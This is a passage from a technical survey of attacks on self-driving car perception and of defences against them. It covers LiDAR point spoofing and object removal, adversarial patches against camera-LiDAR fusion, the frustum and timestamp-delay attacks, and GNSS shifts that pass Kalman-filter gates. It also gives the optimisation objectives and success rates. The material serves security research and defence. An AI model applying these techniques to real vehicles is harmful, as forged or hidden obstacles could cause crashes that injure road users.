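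The researchers first injected points without tailoring them to the detector. They replayed recordings from their own laser and an earlier team's, placed their own recordings in 100 different directions around the car, and generated 100 random patterns of 160 points between 4 and 6 metres away. The detector found no obstacle in any of these tests.

The team then treated the problem as a search for an adversarial example, but one that the laser could produce. A laser can't directly edit the grid of features that Apollo's network receives. The researchers therefore worked out how extra points change each feature. Point counts add up, for example, and the greatest height in a cell changes only if a false point is higher than the real ones. They allowed the search to make just three adjustments to a recorded pattern: rotating it around the sensor, moving it nearer or farther, and stretching its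 height. The search minimised

L = Σ (1 − o · p) · m

over all cells of the grid. Here o is the network's probability that a cell belongs to an obstacle, p is a confidence score, and m is a weight that is greatest at the place where the attacker wants the obstacle. Apollo later compares o and p with its thresholds, so a low L makes it likely that the false obstacle survives the filtering.

Following the gradient alone often failed because the search got stuck where the loss was bumpy over short distances and nearly flat over long ones. Starting the search from many combinations of angle and distance raised the success rate, averaged across patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points, from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the rate reached about 75%. The tests used 300 scans from a single 30-second recording, placed the false obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead, and assumed the attacker had full access to the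 software.

One false obstacle detected by Apollo contained 283 points, although the attacker had added only 20. The others were ordinary reflections from the road, which the software had grouped with the false points because its grid keeps little information about height. Cao and colleagues recommend removing ground reflections before detection.

When the team reused successful 60-point patterns in the following 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds of driving, the patterns still worked more than 75% of the time on average.

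Cao and colleagues also fed successful scans into Baidu's simulator. The software stopped the car from 43 km/h within a second to avoid a false obstacle. Stopping that quickly would require a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, more than ordinary tyres can usually provide. The simulator has no vehicle physics and moves the car exactly as planned, so the result is evidence of the software's decision to stop, not of how a real car would brake. In another test, a car waiting at a red light stayed there after the light turned green, because Apollo goes around a stationary obstacle only if it is at least 15 metres away and the false one was closer.

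### Why so few points were enough

A real car close ahead produces about 2,000 LiDAR points, over 30 times as many as the attack used. To find out why the attack still worked, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, examined real cars that produce few points because they are far away or mostly hidden by another vehicle. A detector has to recognise such cars from a few dozen points, but an unobstructed car directly in front of the sensor can't produce so few.

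The team tested whether detectors could distinguish a real nearby car from the points of a partly hidden or distant car moved closer. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset from Karlsruhe in Germany, and moved them to an unobstructed spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. They did the same with 100 cars that had been more than 30 metres away. All three detectors, including a newer version of Apollo's, reported every moved car, and their confidence nearly always changed by less than 10%.

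This weakness allows a black-box attack, in which the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector. The attacker copies the points of a partly hidden car or calculates them from a three-dimensional model. Sun and colleagues assumed a laser that could inject up to 200 points within 10 degrees, which they had achieved on a stationary LiDAR. In tests on about 15,000 KITTI scans, patterns of more than 60 points fooled each of the three detectors over 80% of the time. By contrast, 20 patterns that the older method had optimised against Apollo never fooled the other two detectors.

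Detectors became easier to fool as their ordinary accuracy improved during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to recognise cars from fragments without learning when a real car would appear as only a fragment. Better training on the same data would therefore not remove the weakness.

### Training a detector on false cars

Adversarial training usually assumes a limit on how much each input value changes. A laser attack is limited instead by how many points the equipment can place, and the changes don't need to be small because nobody looks at the point cloud. Sun and colleagues therefore tried a simpler version of adversarial training, in which they added two false cars of 60 points each to every training scan and trained two detectors not to report them.

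The attack's success rate fell from 83.6% to 70.1% on one detector and from 88.3% to 79.7% on the other. Both detectors also lost more than 10% of their accuracy on the real cars that are hardest to see. This would be expected if a detector judges a group of points mainly by its shape. The points of a false car and a partly hidden real car have the same shape, so a detector that learns to ignore false cars will also miss some partly hidden real ones.

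Unlike the perfect forgery on the two roads, this false car leaves evidence elsewhere in the scan. It lacks the object that would be in front of a real car that was partly hidden. The detectors had this evidence in their input but made little use of it.

### Looking for empty space inside a car

CARLO, a defence by Sun and colleagues, uses this evidence to check each car after detection. When a laser pulse returns from a point, the space between the sensor and that point must be empty. CARLO divides the box around a detected car into small cubes and calculates

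f = (cubes that a laser beam passed through) / (all cubes in the box)

A real car stops the beams at its surface, so most of the box remains unseen and f is low. If a false car consists of 60 points, most beams pass between them and reflect off the road or a building behind the box. These reflections show that most of the box is empty, so f is high. In the team's measurements, the f values for real and false cars did not overlap.

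This calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per car, which is too slow for a busy street. CARLO first runs a faster test, which counts how many of the points in the directions covered by the box lie behind it. Only unclear cases need the full calculation, so the average time falls to 8.5 milliseconds.

With 200 injected points, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time without the CARLO defence and less than 9.5% of the time with it. CARLO reduced the average success rate across all pattern sizes from about 80% to 5.5%. It flagged about 95% of false cars, and at least 99.5% of its alarms were correct.

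The last figure depends on the share of false cars in the test, so it may not hold on the road. If half the cars were false, CARLO wrongly flagged about 1 in 200 real ones. At that rate, on a road where an attacker forges 1 car in 1,000, it would raise about five wrong alarms for every right one. Sun and colleagues found that all the wrong alarms in the test concerned cars at least 40 metres away, where a brief error matters less.

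They also designed an adaptive attack. Filling the box with points is difficult, so the attacker tries to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would contain less empty space. The attack failed, but it could only rotate the whole pattern or change its distance, which hardly affects the size of the box. An attacker who optimised the position of each point separately would have more freedom.

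### Giving the detector the sensor's own view

Sun and colleagues' other defence, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector itself. A hidden car may be 10 metres from the lorry that hides it, so a network that mainly compares neighbouring points in three-dimensional space may not connect them. From the sensor's position, though, they appear side by side. SVF arranges the points as an image from that position, and one network estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. The detector then receives the original points and these probabilities.

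Forcing the detector to use the sensor's view appears to be essential. The team rebuilt two existing designs that combine this view with a three-dimensional one, and the attack worked as well on both as it had before, because the networks had learned to rely on the three-dimensional view. With SVF, the attack's success rate at 200 points fell from more than 95% to less than 4.5%, and its average success rate fell to about 2.3%. The detectors' accuracy on real cars of medium difficulty dropped by 2 to 3 percentage points. An adaptive attack tried to raise the average vehicle probability of the false points, but the average never reached 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles. This attack, too, could only move the pattern as a whole.

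### Checking for a shadow

Empty space inside the box is a weaker clue for pedestrians and cyclists, because their boxes are small and even real ones produce few points. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, look behind the object instead. A solid object blocks the laser, so the ground behind it should contain no points. For an object of height h whose far edge is at distance d from a LiDAR mounted at height H, the length of this shadow is

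l = d · h / (H − h)

If the LiDAR is 1.8 metres above the road, an object 1 metre high with its far edge 8 metres away has a shadow 10 metres long.

The team labelled 607 objects in 120 KITTI scans by hand and found shadows behind 98.3% of them, but behind only 41 of the 45 pedestrians (91.1%). A shadow is hard to assign to an object when, for example, a person stands directly in front of a car, so the check has less evidence to use in crowded scenes, where pedestrians are common.

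*Shadow-Catcher* calculates where an object's shadow should be and scores the points inside it, giving less weight to those that are probably measurement errors. It recognised abnormal shadows with more than 94% accuracy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and took 3 to 21 milliseconds per object.

An attacker might exploit this defence by placing false points in a real pedestrian's shadow, so that the vehicle classifies the pedestrian as false. To prevent this, the researchers added a classifier, which was 96% accurate at distinguishing false objects from real ones with disturbed shadows. They also tested an adaptive version of this attack, in which the attacker knew the whole method, and report that the defence withstood it. Any remaining errors would be dangerous if the vehicle ignored every object that failed the check.

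### How dense a forgery has to be

A false object can cast its own shadow. LiDARs normally report only the strongest return, so every false point replaces a genuine one, usually on the ground or a building behind it. A false object with a point in every laser direction would have a complete shadow.

The number of points this takes depends on distance. The table shows averages that Hau and colleagues measured in KITTI, a dataset recorded with a 64-line LiDAR.

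| Distance | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Empty ground, 2 × 2 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 4,858 | 1,187 | 1,718 | 1,295 |
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 455 | 651 | 859 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 207 | 263 | 288 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 99 | 125 | 196 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 62 | 78 | 103 |

With 200 points, an attacker can imitate an average pedestrian at 10 to 15 metres but an average car only at 20 to 25 metres. A fake car at 5 to 10 metres would have about a tenth of the points it needs, and CARLO, SVF and the shadow check detect this shortage. Hau and colleagues consider their shadow check reliable only up to about 10 metres, because beyond that the attacker has enough points to clear a realistic shadow.

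Hau and colleagues write that no defence would work against an attacker whose forged points match the LiDAR's density. Sun and colleagues put the limit of their defence at around 1,500 plausible points for a nearby car, and conclude that if an attacker could forge that many, emergency braking would be the safer choice.

Three years later, Sato and colleagues' device forged points nearly as dense as those of an older 16-line LiDAR, leaving almost no gaps for a free-space check to detect. The software checks are therefore most useful when the sensor itself prevents dense, accurate forgeries. Random timing helps newer LiDARs do this.

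### Comparing successive scans

A spoofed car may look convincing in a single LiDAR scan even if no real car could have reached that position since the previous scan. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) points out that the earlier defences examined one scan at a time, and proposes checking whether an object's motion across several scans is physically possible.

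Such a check can use flaws that don't appear in a single scan, so a dense forgery may still have them. Sato and colleagues' dense shapes, for example, jumped from one scan to the next. The older attack on Apollo has a different flaw, which is that it doesn't work in every scan. If a pattern works in 75% of scans and its failures are independent, it has only about a 1.3% chance (0.75¹⁵) of working in 15 scans in a row. Real failures probably come in clusters, which would make long runs more likely, but the false car would still tend to disappear now and then.

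Detectors sometimes lose real cars for a scan or two, so the check must tolerate short gaps and small jumps. It must also accept people who step out from behind a van, so an adaptive attacker could make a false object first appear at the edge of a parked vehicle.

### Making objects disappear

CARLO, *Shadow-Catcher* and similar defences check objects that the detector has reported, so they have nothing to check when an attacker makes the detector miss a real object.

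Hau, Co and colleagues (2021), in *Object Removal Attacks on LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, studied this with the same limits of 200 points and 10 degrees. Their simulated attacker selects points on an object at random and replaces each with a false point farther away in the same direction. The attacker must know where the object is but needs no knowledge of the detector.

The table gives the average precision of two detectors on objects of medium difficulty in 3,769 KITTI scans. *TOG* also used this kind of score.

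| Points moved, at most | PointRCNN: cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Point-GNN: cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.6% | 54.9% | 56.3% | 88.8% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 78.3% | 70.3% | 64.2% |
| 60 | 48.0% | 32.0% | 19.1% | 53.7% | 48.1% | 27.0% |
| 200 | 31.1% | 19.0% | 9.4% | 28.0% | 26.6% | 3.7% |

When the attacker could move 200 points, both detectors found less than a quarter of the pedestrians and cyclists. The attack was much weaker on objects within about 11 metres, because they have more points than the attacker can move. A vehicle would therefore often detect a hidden pedestrian once it was close, but at 50 km/h it covers 11 metres in 0.8 seconds, which is too short a time to stop.

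These figures come from randomly chosen points, so an attacker who chose them carefully could probably do better with the same number. The limit of 200 points is also out of date for older sensors, since later laser attacks erased several thousand points from a 16-line LiDAR. Hau and colleagues did not test a defence, but planned to look for one that also uses cameras.

### What recorded scans leave out

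A test that adds points to a file does not require aiming a laser. A LiDAR window 7 centimetres high spans 0.4 degrees from 10 metres away. When a car passes at that distance at 43 km/h, an attacker at the roadside has to turn the laser by up to 69 degrees per second to follow it. A wider beam makes this easier but spreads the laser's power over a larger area.

Timing is also easier in a data file than with a real laser. Sun and colleagues could place laser points only to within about 10 centimetres and produced just two of their designed patterns with the laser. When they added these points to KITTI scans, the three detectors reported a car between 75% and 98% of the time. This suggests the attack still works despite small errors in position, but the LiDAR was stationary when they recorded the points.

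How researchers combine real and false data can also affect the result. Cao and colleagues added false points but left in the genuine points behind them, which a LiDAR that keeps only the strongest return would have lost. They also inserted points from a 16-line sensor into scans from a 64-line one.

Recorded vehicles do not react to the software's decisions. If the software decides to brake, the next scan in the file still shows the road from a car that did not brake. Errors therefore can't build up as they might on a real road, and the car can't recover from them by getting a better view.

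Weather affects both the attack and the defence. Kim and Kaur (2024) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that heavy rain, fog and snow disrupt LiDAR data, and that reflective surfaces can produce false readings without any attacker. CARLO's thresholds come from KITTI scans and would need testing under these conditions. In fog, a beam that passes through a false car may never return, leaving CARLO with no evidence that the space inside the car is empty.

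## Tests of combined camera, LiDAR and radar perception

A false car in a LiDAR scan does not appear in the camera's image or the radar's echoes. Most of the dataset tests left out the camera and radar, so they can't show whether a complete vehicle would have acted on the false scan. Manufacturers combine several kinds of sensor mainly because each has weaknesses in ordinary driving. Cameras, for example, work poorly in the dark. Combining sensors also makes attacks harder, but how much harder depends on how the software merges the data.

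### The case for a second kind of sensor

Cameras, LiDAR and radar respond to different signals, so a signal that imitates a car to one of them normally has no effect on the others. An attacker who wants a camera and a LiDAR to detect the same false car therefore has to forge two very different signals. The false LiDAR points must lie in the same direction as the false image. Both forgeries must arrive at nearly the same time, because vehicles pair images with scans taken within tens of milliseconds of each other (Khan and Hasan, 2026, *Cross-Modal Phantom*).

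Even two fairly reliable attacks would often fail to work at the same time. Cao and colleagues' 60-point laser pattern created a false obstacle in about 75% of scans, and Wang and colleagues' printed poster created a false car in 49% of attempts in sunlight. If a vehicle accepted only cars that both its LiDAR and its camera detected, and the two attacks succeeded independently, both would succeed in about 37% of frames.

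In their survey of attacks on cars and drones, Zhang and colleagues conclude from published benchmarks that fusion makes vehicles more robust against attacks on a single sensor. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues report figures that support this in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. They gave outdated data to BEVFusion, which combines camera and LiDAR data in a shared top-down map before detecting objects. Its mean average precision over ten object classes was 68.4% with current data, 24.8% when both sensors' data were one frame old, 48.6% when only the LiDAR data were old, and 57.6% when only the images were old. Having current data from one sensor therefore prevented 55% to 75% of the loss that occurred when both sensors' data were old.

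These scores barely changed when the delay grew from one frame to five, although the objects should have moved farther. Shahriar and colleagues do not explain this, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that a second sensor helped.

### How rarely researchers test attacks on fused systems

Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on a fused system. They also traced how each attack could lead from a false measurement to a crash or an emergency stop. In their analysis, most LiDAR attacks have this effect only if the LiDAR dominates the fused result, and several camera attacks do so only if the vehicle uses cameras alone. A success rate of 80% for such an attack therefore applies only when its condition is met, and the original experiments did not measure how often that would happen.

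Khan and colleagues found a similar gap in their survey of 48 studies of attacks on road vehicles. Only seven examined systems that fuse several sensors, and two of those concerned the vehicle's position rather than the objects around it. Only 15 of the 48 included real-world tests. Sixteen studies recommended multi-sensor defences, but often without evidence that they would stop the attack in question.

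Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a widespread assumption that redundancy alone makes a system secure, and partly to practical obstacles. Attacking two sensors at once takes synchronised equipment, and university researchers rarely have access to the fusion software of commercial vehicles.

### The argument for cameras alone

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, which relies on cameras for automated driving, argued in 2025 that adding other kinds of sensor can make a car less safe. If the LiDAR or radar readings conflict with the camera's, the software has to select which to use, and it may select the wrong one.

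This argument is strongest for a car with exactly two sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real cars and reports a car on 1% of empty roads, and that their errors are independent. The table shows the error rates under different decision rules. The last two columns show how often an attacker who completely controls one sensor succeeds.

| The vehicle accepts a car if | Real cars missed | False cars on empty roads | Attacker adds a car | Attacker hides a car |
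|---|---|---|---|---|
| the camera reports it (no other sensor) | 1% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| camera and LiDAR both report it | 1.99% | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| camera or LiDAR reports it | 0.01% | 1.99% | 100% | 1% |
| at least two of camera, LiDAR and radar report it | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.99% | 1.99% |

A car with two sensors can brake when either one reports an obstacle, or only when both do. The first rule stops an attacker who can fool only one sensor from hiding a real obstacle, but faking one is as easy as before. The second rule stops that attacker from faking an obstacle, but hiding one is as easy as before. The attacker can also choose which sensor to attack. Under the first rule, for example, someone who can't fool the camera can aim a laser at the LiDAR instead.

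A third sensor largely solves this problem, consistent with the rule that correcting one false reading takes three sensors. Real sensors will perform worse than the table indicates because some objects, such as a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, are hard for all of them to detect. Radar also captures too little detail to confirm every object that a camera or LiDAR reports.

Even with only two sensors, the second is useful if the software can delay choosing between them. A car without LiDAR avoids conflicts between the two sensors, but it has no other measurement that could reveal a camera error, such as one caused by Wang and colleagues' poster. A car that detects a conflict can slow down and take more measurements before deciding. Ordinary errors also cause conflicts, so the car will sometimes slow down unnecessarily when nobody is attacking.

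In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) tested an attack that succeeded against all six detectors that combined cameras with LiDAR. It also succeeded against one camera-only detector.

### A printed patch that overrides the LiDAR

Cheng and colleagues attacked only the camera, although LiDAR contributes more to these detectors' accuracy. They chose the camera because an attacker can print a patch cheaply but needs special equipment to falsify a LiDAR scan. The LiDAR data remained intact and still contained the target object.

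The attack works because most current detectors merge numerical features from both sensors before they decide whether an object is present. As a simplified example, suppose a network calculates

s = 2a + b

where a is the evidence for a car from the LiDAR and b is the evidence from the camera, and it reports a car if s is above 0. If ordinary images only produce values of b between −1 and 1, a clear LiDAR reading of a = 1 always prevails, since s is at least 1. A patch that produces b = −5 lowers s to −3, and the car disappears. The LiDAR has twice the weight, but nothing keeps the camera's value within its usual range.

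To find the parts of an image where a patch would have the most effect, Cheng and colleagues let an optimiser replace any pixels but penalised each replacement. It minimised

L_adv(x′, l) + λ · L_mask(M), with x′ = x · (1 − M) + p · M

Here x is the original image, l is the unaltered LiDAR scan, p contains the new pixels, and M is a mask that sets how much each pixel changes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). L_adv is low when the detector gives real objects low scores, L_mask is low when the mask covers little of the image, and λ balances the two. After thousands of steps, the mask stays high only where changes help the attack.

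For some detectors, the sensitive areas were almost entirely on the objects, so a patch had to be attached to the car it was meant to hide. For two detectors, these areas extended across the whole scene, and a patch on the road or a wall could hide nearby pedestrians and cars.

In tests on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, a patch on the target object reduced its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156. A patch on the background reduced the mean average precision of the two detectors that were sensitive to a wider area of the image from 82.4% to 35.3%. The effect of a patch also depended on how the detector combined its sensor data. In one scene, a conventional patch on the road hid nearby objects from one fused detector but had no effect on another. Cheng and colleagues report that the attack also worked in a simulator and with physical patches.

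These patches are adversarial objects, like the road poster. A correct LiDAR measurement protects the vehicle against such objects only if the fusion software gives it more weight than the image.

### A false distance for a real car

A camera does not measure distance, so the box around a car in an image corresponds to a pyramid of space that widens away from the lens. LiDAR points anywhere in this space match the same pixels. The frustum attack, which Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues published in 2022, is named after the shape of this space, since a frustum is a pyramid with its tip cut off. The attacker places false LiDAR points in line with a real car, so that they match the car in the camera image but give a false distance.

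Khan and colleagues consider the attack hard to detect because both sensors indicate the same kind of object. Zhang and colleagues say it succeeds because the chosen region lets the manipulated LiDAR data dominate the fused result.

The rule for matching the sensors' reports limits how far an attacker can move the car. Late fusion projects the LiDAR's box onto the image and measures the overlap with the camera's box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The apparent width and height of a car are both proportional to 1/d, where d is its distance. If a false car of the same size appears at a shorter distance d′, and the smaller box lies inside the larger one, the overlap is

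(d′/d)²

With a real car at 30 metres and a required overlap of 0.5, the false car can be as close as 21 metres or, by the same calculation, as far away as 42 metres. A car that seems too close may cause unnecessary braking. One that seems too far away is more dangerous, because the vehicle then overestimates the free road ahead, by up to 12 metres in this example.

A stricter rule would narrow this range but reject more genuine matches, since the boxes around real objects rarely line up perfectly. The attacker also needs a real car in the right direction, so the method can't put a false car on an empty road. The false points must still pass any checks for empty space inside the car and for plausible motion.

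### One object that misleads both detectors

An attacker doesn't have to coordinate two signals if a single object can mislead both detectors. Cao, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this approach in 2021 with a 3D-printed object that a vehicle's camera and LiDAR software both failed to detect. The object's shape determines where the laser points fall and also how light and shadow appear in the image. An optimiser can therefore adjust the shape z to reduce both detectors' scores together. In simplified form, it minimises

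L_camera(image(z)) + L_LiDAR(points(z))

where each L is low when that detector misses the object. Both sensors measure the object correctly, and both detectors misinterpret the result.

The table of decision rules assumes that an attacker controls one sensor. An object of this kind defeats two at once, so even a system that requires detection by two of three sensors fails to report it. Khan and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

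The designer of such an object normally has to know the detectors in detail. The printed object also has to work at changing distances and angles, and Zhang and colleagues say a key difficulty is that real roads differ from idealised design conditions. These limits depend on the detectors and the object, and have little to do with how many sensors the vehicle has. Replacing one of the detectors with a different model might therefore protect the vehicle more than adding another camera.

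### Images and scans from different moments

Fusion relies on the camera and LiDAR data describing the same moment. In the DejaVu attack by Shahriar and colleagues, the vehicle receives a genuine but outdated scan or image with a current timestamp. This resembles a relay attack, except that the delay occurs on the vehicle's internal network instead of outside the sensor. The attacker needs access to that network, for example through the diagnostic port, a remote software flaw or a supplier.

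The table shows the mean average precision of two detectors when some of their data were one frame old.

| Outdated data | MVXNet: cars | MVXNet: pedestrians | BEVFusion: cars | BEVFusion: pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 88.1% |
| Camera only | 84.1% | 87.6% | 82.2% | 85.0% |
| LiDAR only | 9.7% | 34.2% | 30.5% | 57.2% |
| Both | 9.7% | 34.2% | 9.6% | 25.6% |

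Shahriar and colleagues tested MVXNet on KITTI and found that old images made no measurable difference to its results. The detector relied so heavily on LiDAR that the camera could neither cause errors nor correct them. A vehicle using it would therefore have little redundancy between the two sensors. BEVFusion relied more on its cameras, which prevented part of the loss in accuracy when the LiDAR data were old.

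The 88.5% loss that Shahriar and colleagues emphasise, a fall from 84.1% to 9.7%, can include cars that were detected in the wrong place. KITTI's usual rule counts a car as detected only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. From a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, a parked car gets 1 metre closer in the tenth of a second between two scans. If a box 4 metres long is out of place by 1 metre, the overlap is 60%, and the detection counts as an error. A vehicle would often still avoid a car whose position was wrong by a metre, but the error grows with the delay and would be 5 metres after five frames.

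Which sensor is most damaging to delay depends on the task. Shahriar and colleagues also tested software that follows cars from frame to frame, using a score that falls when the software misses cars, reports cars that aren't there or confuses one car with another. Images three frames old reduced the score from 82.1% to 22.1%, while LiDAR data five frames old reduced it only to 80.5%. When both were five frames old, the score was 80.9%, so the mismatch between the sensors caused the damage, not the age of the data alone. An attacker would therefore delay the camera to disrupt tracking, or the LiDAR to displace detected objects.

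The team also built a small network of three single-board computers to test the software that pairs images with LiDAR scans. When they shifted the timestamps of the LiDAR messages by 5 seconds, the software paired images with the wrong scans, because it compared only the timestamps.

In a closed-loop simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving system, the attacker sent old scans with new timestamps just before the genuine scans were due. In one case, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Shahriar and colleagues give no success rate over repeated runs and did not test the attack on a physical vehicle.

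They suggest protecting timestamps with cryptographic signatures and hardware clocks. This would stop another computer on the network from posing as the LiDAR, but it would not stop an attacker who controls the LiDAR's own electronics and can sign false times.

### A phantom object in both sensors

Khan and Hasan challenged the assumption that two sensors will not detect the same false object. In their proposed attack, an infrared projector would make the camera detect a pedestrian or car, and a second device would add matching points to the LiDAR scan. They built neither device, but simulated the attack by inserting cars and pedestrians from recorded KITTI scenes into 400 other scenes. They pasted a picture into each image and a cluster of points into each scan, 20 to 40 metres ahead.

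An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the right class of object at the intended place with a score above 0.5. The attack succeeded for 176 of 200 cars and 166 of 200 pedestrians, or 85.5% overall. Khan and Hasan conclude that false agreement between the sensors can defeat fusion.

The experiment does not establish this, because it can't separate the effect of the false image from that of the false points. Khan and Hasan report no tests of false points with an unaltered image, a false image with unaltered points, or the two forgeries in different places. If false points alone had produced about 342 detections, the camera data would have contributed nothing.

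Some evidence suggests that this is what happened. The detector relies on PointPillars, a network designed for LiDAR point clouds. The paper explains in general terms how early fusion attaches image features to LiDAR points, but it doesn't identify the network that extracted those features. One figure shows an unmodified camera image beside a LiDAR scan in which the detector reports a false pedestrian after the researchers injected points. This suggests that the injected points alone were enough to fool the detector, although it doesn't prove that the detector received that image. In earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, three LiDAR-only detectors also reported every real car whose points the team had moved to a new place.

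The 85.5% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector finds real objects at the same distance. The inserted objects were copies of real ones, so any good detector should report them. When this detector did, its output was correct for the data it received.

The distance made the task easier because a LiDAR records fewer points on distant objects, so a forgery needs fewer too. The forged pedestrians that were detected had a median score of 0.56, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.56 would have removed about half of them.

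Khan and colleagues describe a smaller version of the experiment in their survey and list obstacles to carrying it out on a road. The projector would need much more power to get through a car camera's infrared filter, but too much light would saturate the pixels. Sunlight and distance would blur the pattern, and the attacker would have to update both forgeries continuously as the vehicle moved. Two of the survey's three authors also wrote *Cross-Modal Phantom*, so the two works do not confirm each other independently.

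A coordinated attack is still possible in principle, and fusion couldn't detect one that forged every sensor's data perfectly. To learn how closely real forgeries would have to match each other, researchers would need to test a detector that has been shown to use its camera, and vary the distance and delay between the false image and the false points.

### What a vehicle can do when its sensors disagree

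With late fusion, a patch can change what the camera detects but can't alter the features extracted from the LiDAR data. If the camera detects an empty road and the LiDAR detects a car, the decision rule determines the result, with the consequences shown in the table. However, late fusion may lose faint evidence. If a distant pedestrian scores just below each sensor's threshold, neither sensor detects the pedestrian, although the combined data might have been sufficient. According to Cheng and colleagues, current detectors mainly merge features because this performs better.

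Cross-sensor checks raise an alarm when they find a contradiction. Shahriar and colleagues describe three systems. PhyScout checks for conflicts between sensors. PercepGuard checks whether an object's motion fits its label, so it could flag a "pedestrian" that moves like a car. *Connecting the Dots* checks for objects that do not fit their surroundings. Shahriar and colleagues argue that all three would miss a slightly outdated scan, because its contents are real and plausible, but they did not test this.

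If the software allows the camera and LiDAR measurements of a car's position to differ by 1 metre, it can miss a 50-millisecond delay in one sensor's data at a relative speed of 20 metres per second. A tighter tolerance would catch shorter delays but cause more alarms from ordinary measurement errors.

An alarm does not show which sensor is wrong. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that the vehicle respond to low confidence by slowing down, keeping a greater distance or handing over some control. These are sensible precautions against a collision, but an attacker could trigger them to obstruct traffic.

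Trust estimation gives each sensor a weight instead of an equal vote. A common method weights each measurement by its normal precision. If the camera measures a distance x₁ with a typical error σ₁ and the LiDAR measures x₂ with a typical error σ₂, the combined estimate is

x̂ = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose the camera correctly measures a distance of 30 metres, with a typical error of 3 metres, while an attacker makes the LiDAR show 12 metres with its usual error of 10 centimetres. The combined estimate is 12.02 metres. The camera has little effect because the weights reflect how precise each sensor is in normal use, not how likely it is that someone has falsified its reading.

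The software can instead base a sensor's trust on its record. After m comparisons that confirmed the sensor and n that contradicted it, a simple trust score is

T = (m + 1) / (m + n + 2)

A sensor with 998 confirmations and no contradictions has a score of 0.999. A one-second attack that produces ten contradictory scans reduces it only to 0.989. If the software considers just the last 20 comparisons, the same ten contradictions reduce the score to 0.5. But one second of glare from a low sun could then also reduce a working camera's score to 0.5.

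When two sensors disagree, the software needs a third measurement or a prediction from earlier frames to decide which one to trust less. If it compares each sensor with the fused result instead, an attacker who has the most influence on that result can make the accurate sensor appear unreliable.

Another vehicle can provide an independent view. A laser aimed at one car's LiDAR normally does not affect a second car's scan, which may show empty space where the first car detects an obstacle. Zhang and colleagues list several methods that check whether vehicles agree, including sharing camera data with trust scores and comparing LiDAR scans. If two cars disagree, these methods can give less weight to the one that other vehicles contradict. With only two cars and no record of past reliability, the methods cannot identify which car is wrong, the same problem that arises with two sensors.

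Sharing views between cars gives little protection against an adversarial object if all the cars use the same detector, because they may all make the same mistake. Sharing also lets an attacker send false reports. A digital signature can show which vehicle sent a report, but not whether its sensor data are correct. An attacker who obtains several vehicle identities could send enough false reports to outvote the accurate ones.

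Zhang and colleagues note that the benefit also depends on communication quality. If a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, a report that arrives 100 milliseconds late places it 2 metres from its true position. Unless the receiver corrects for the delay, it may treat a genuine report as a contradiction. To make the correction, the receiver needs an accurate timestamp and an estimate of the other car's speed, both of which come from the sender.

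## Tests of position estimates that combine several sensors

Self-driving cars also combine sensors to find their own position on a map. In most designs, only the localisation software determines whether the car is in the middle of its lane, so a car that detects every obstacle correctly can still drive off the road if that software is wrong. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 18 robotics papers from 2018 and 2019 on localisation software, 14 of which used a Kalman filter to merge the sensors' data.

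### How a Kalman filter weighs a new position

A Kalman filter keeps an estimate of the vehicle's position and of how uncertain that position is. It first predicts the next position from the accelerometers and gyroscopes, which makes the estimate slightly more uncertain. It then corrects the prediction when a new position arrives from the satellite receiver or from the LiDAR software, which matches each scan to a map. For a position along one line, the steps are

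innovation: ν = z − x

gain: K = P / (P + R)

new estimate: x + K · ν

new variance: (1 − K) · P

Here x is the predicted position, z is the measured one, and P and R are their respective variances, the squares of their typical errors. The innovation, ν = z − x, is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and the gain is the fraction of it that the filter adds to the prediction. Before this correction, a gate rejects measurements that are too far from the prediction. A three-sigma gate accepts a measurement if ν²/(P + R) is at most 9.

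Suppose GNSS has a typical error of 10 centimetres, so R is 0.01 m², and the filter's prediction is exactly right. If an attacker shifts the GNSS position sideways by 0.3 metres, the result depends on how uncertain the filter already was.

| | Uncertain filter | Confident filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance before the measurement | 0.04 m² (20 cm) | 0.0025 m² (5 cm) |
| Gain | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| False shift of the estimate | 0.24 m | 0.06 m |
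| ν²/(P + R) | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| Variance afterwards | 0.008 m² | 0.002 m² |

Both filters accept the false position at a three-sigma gate, but the uncertain one moves four times as far. Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual threshold, which is stricter and rejects about 5% of genuine measurements. Only the uncertain filter would still accept the false position at that threshold. The largest offset that passes it moves the uncertain filter by 0.35 metres and the confident one by 0.04.

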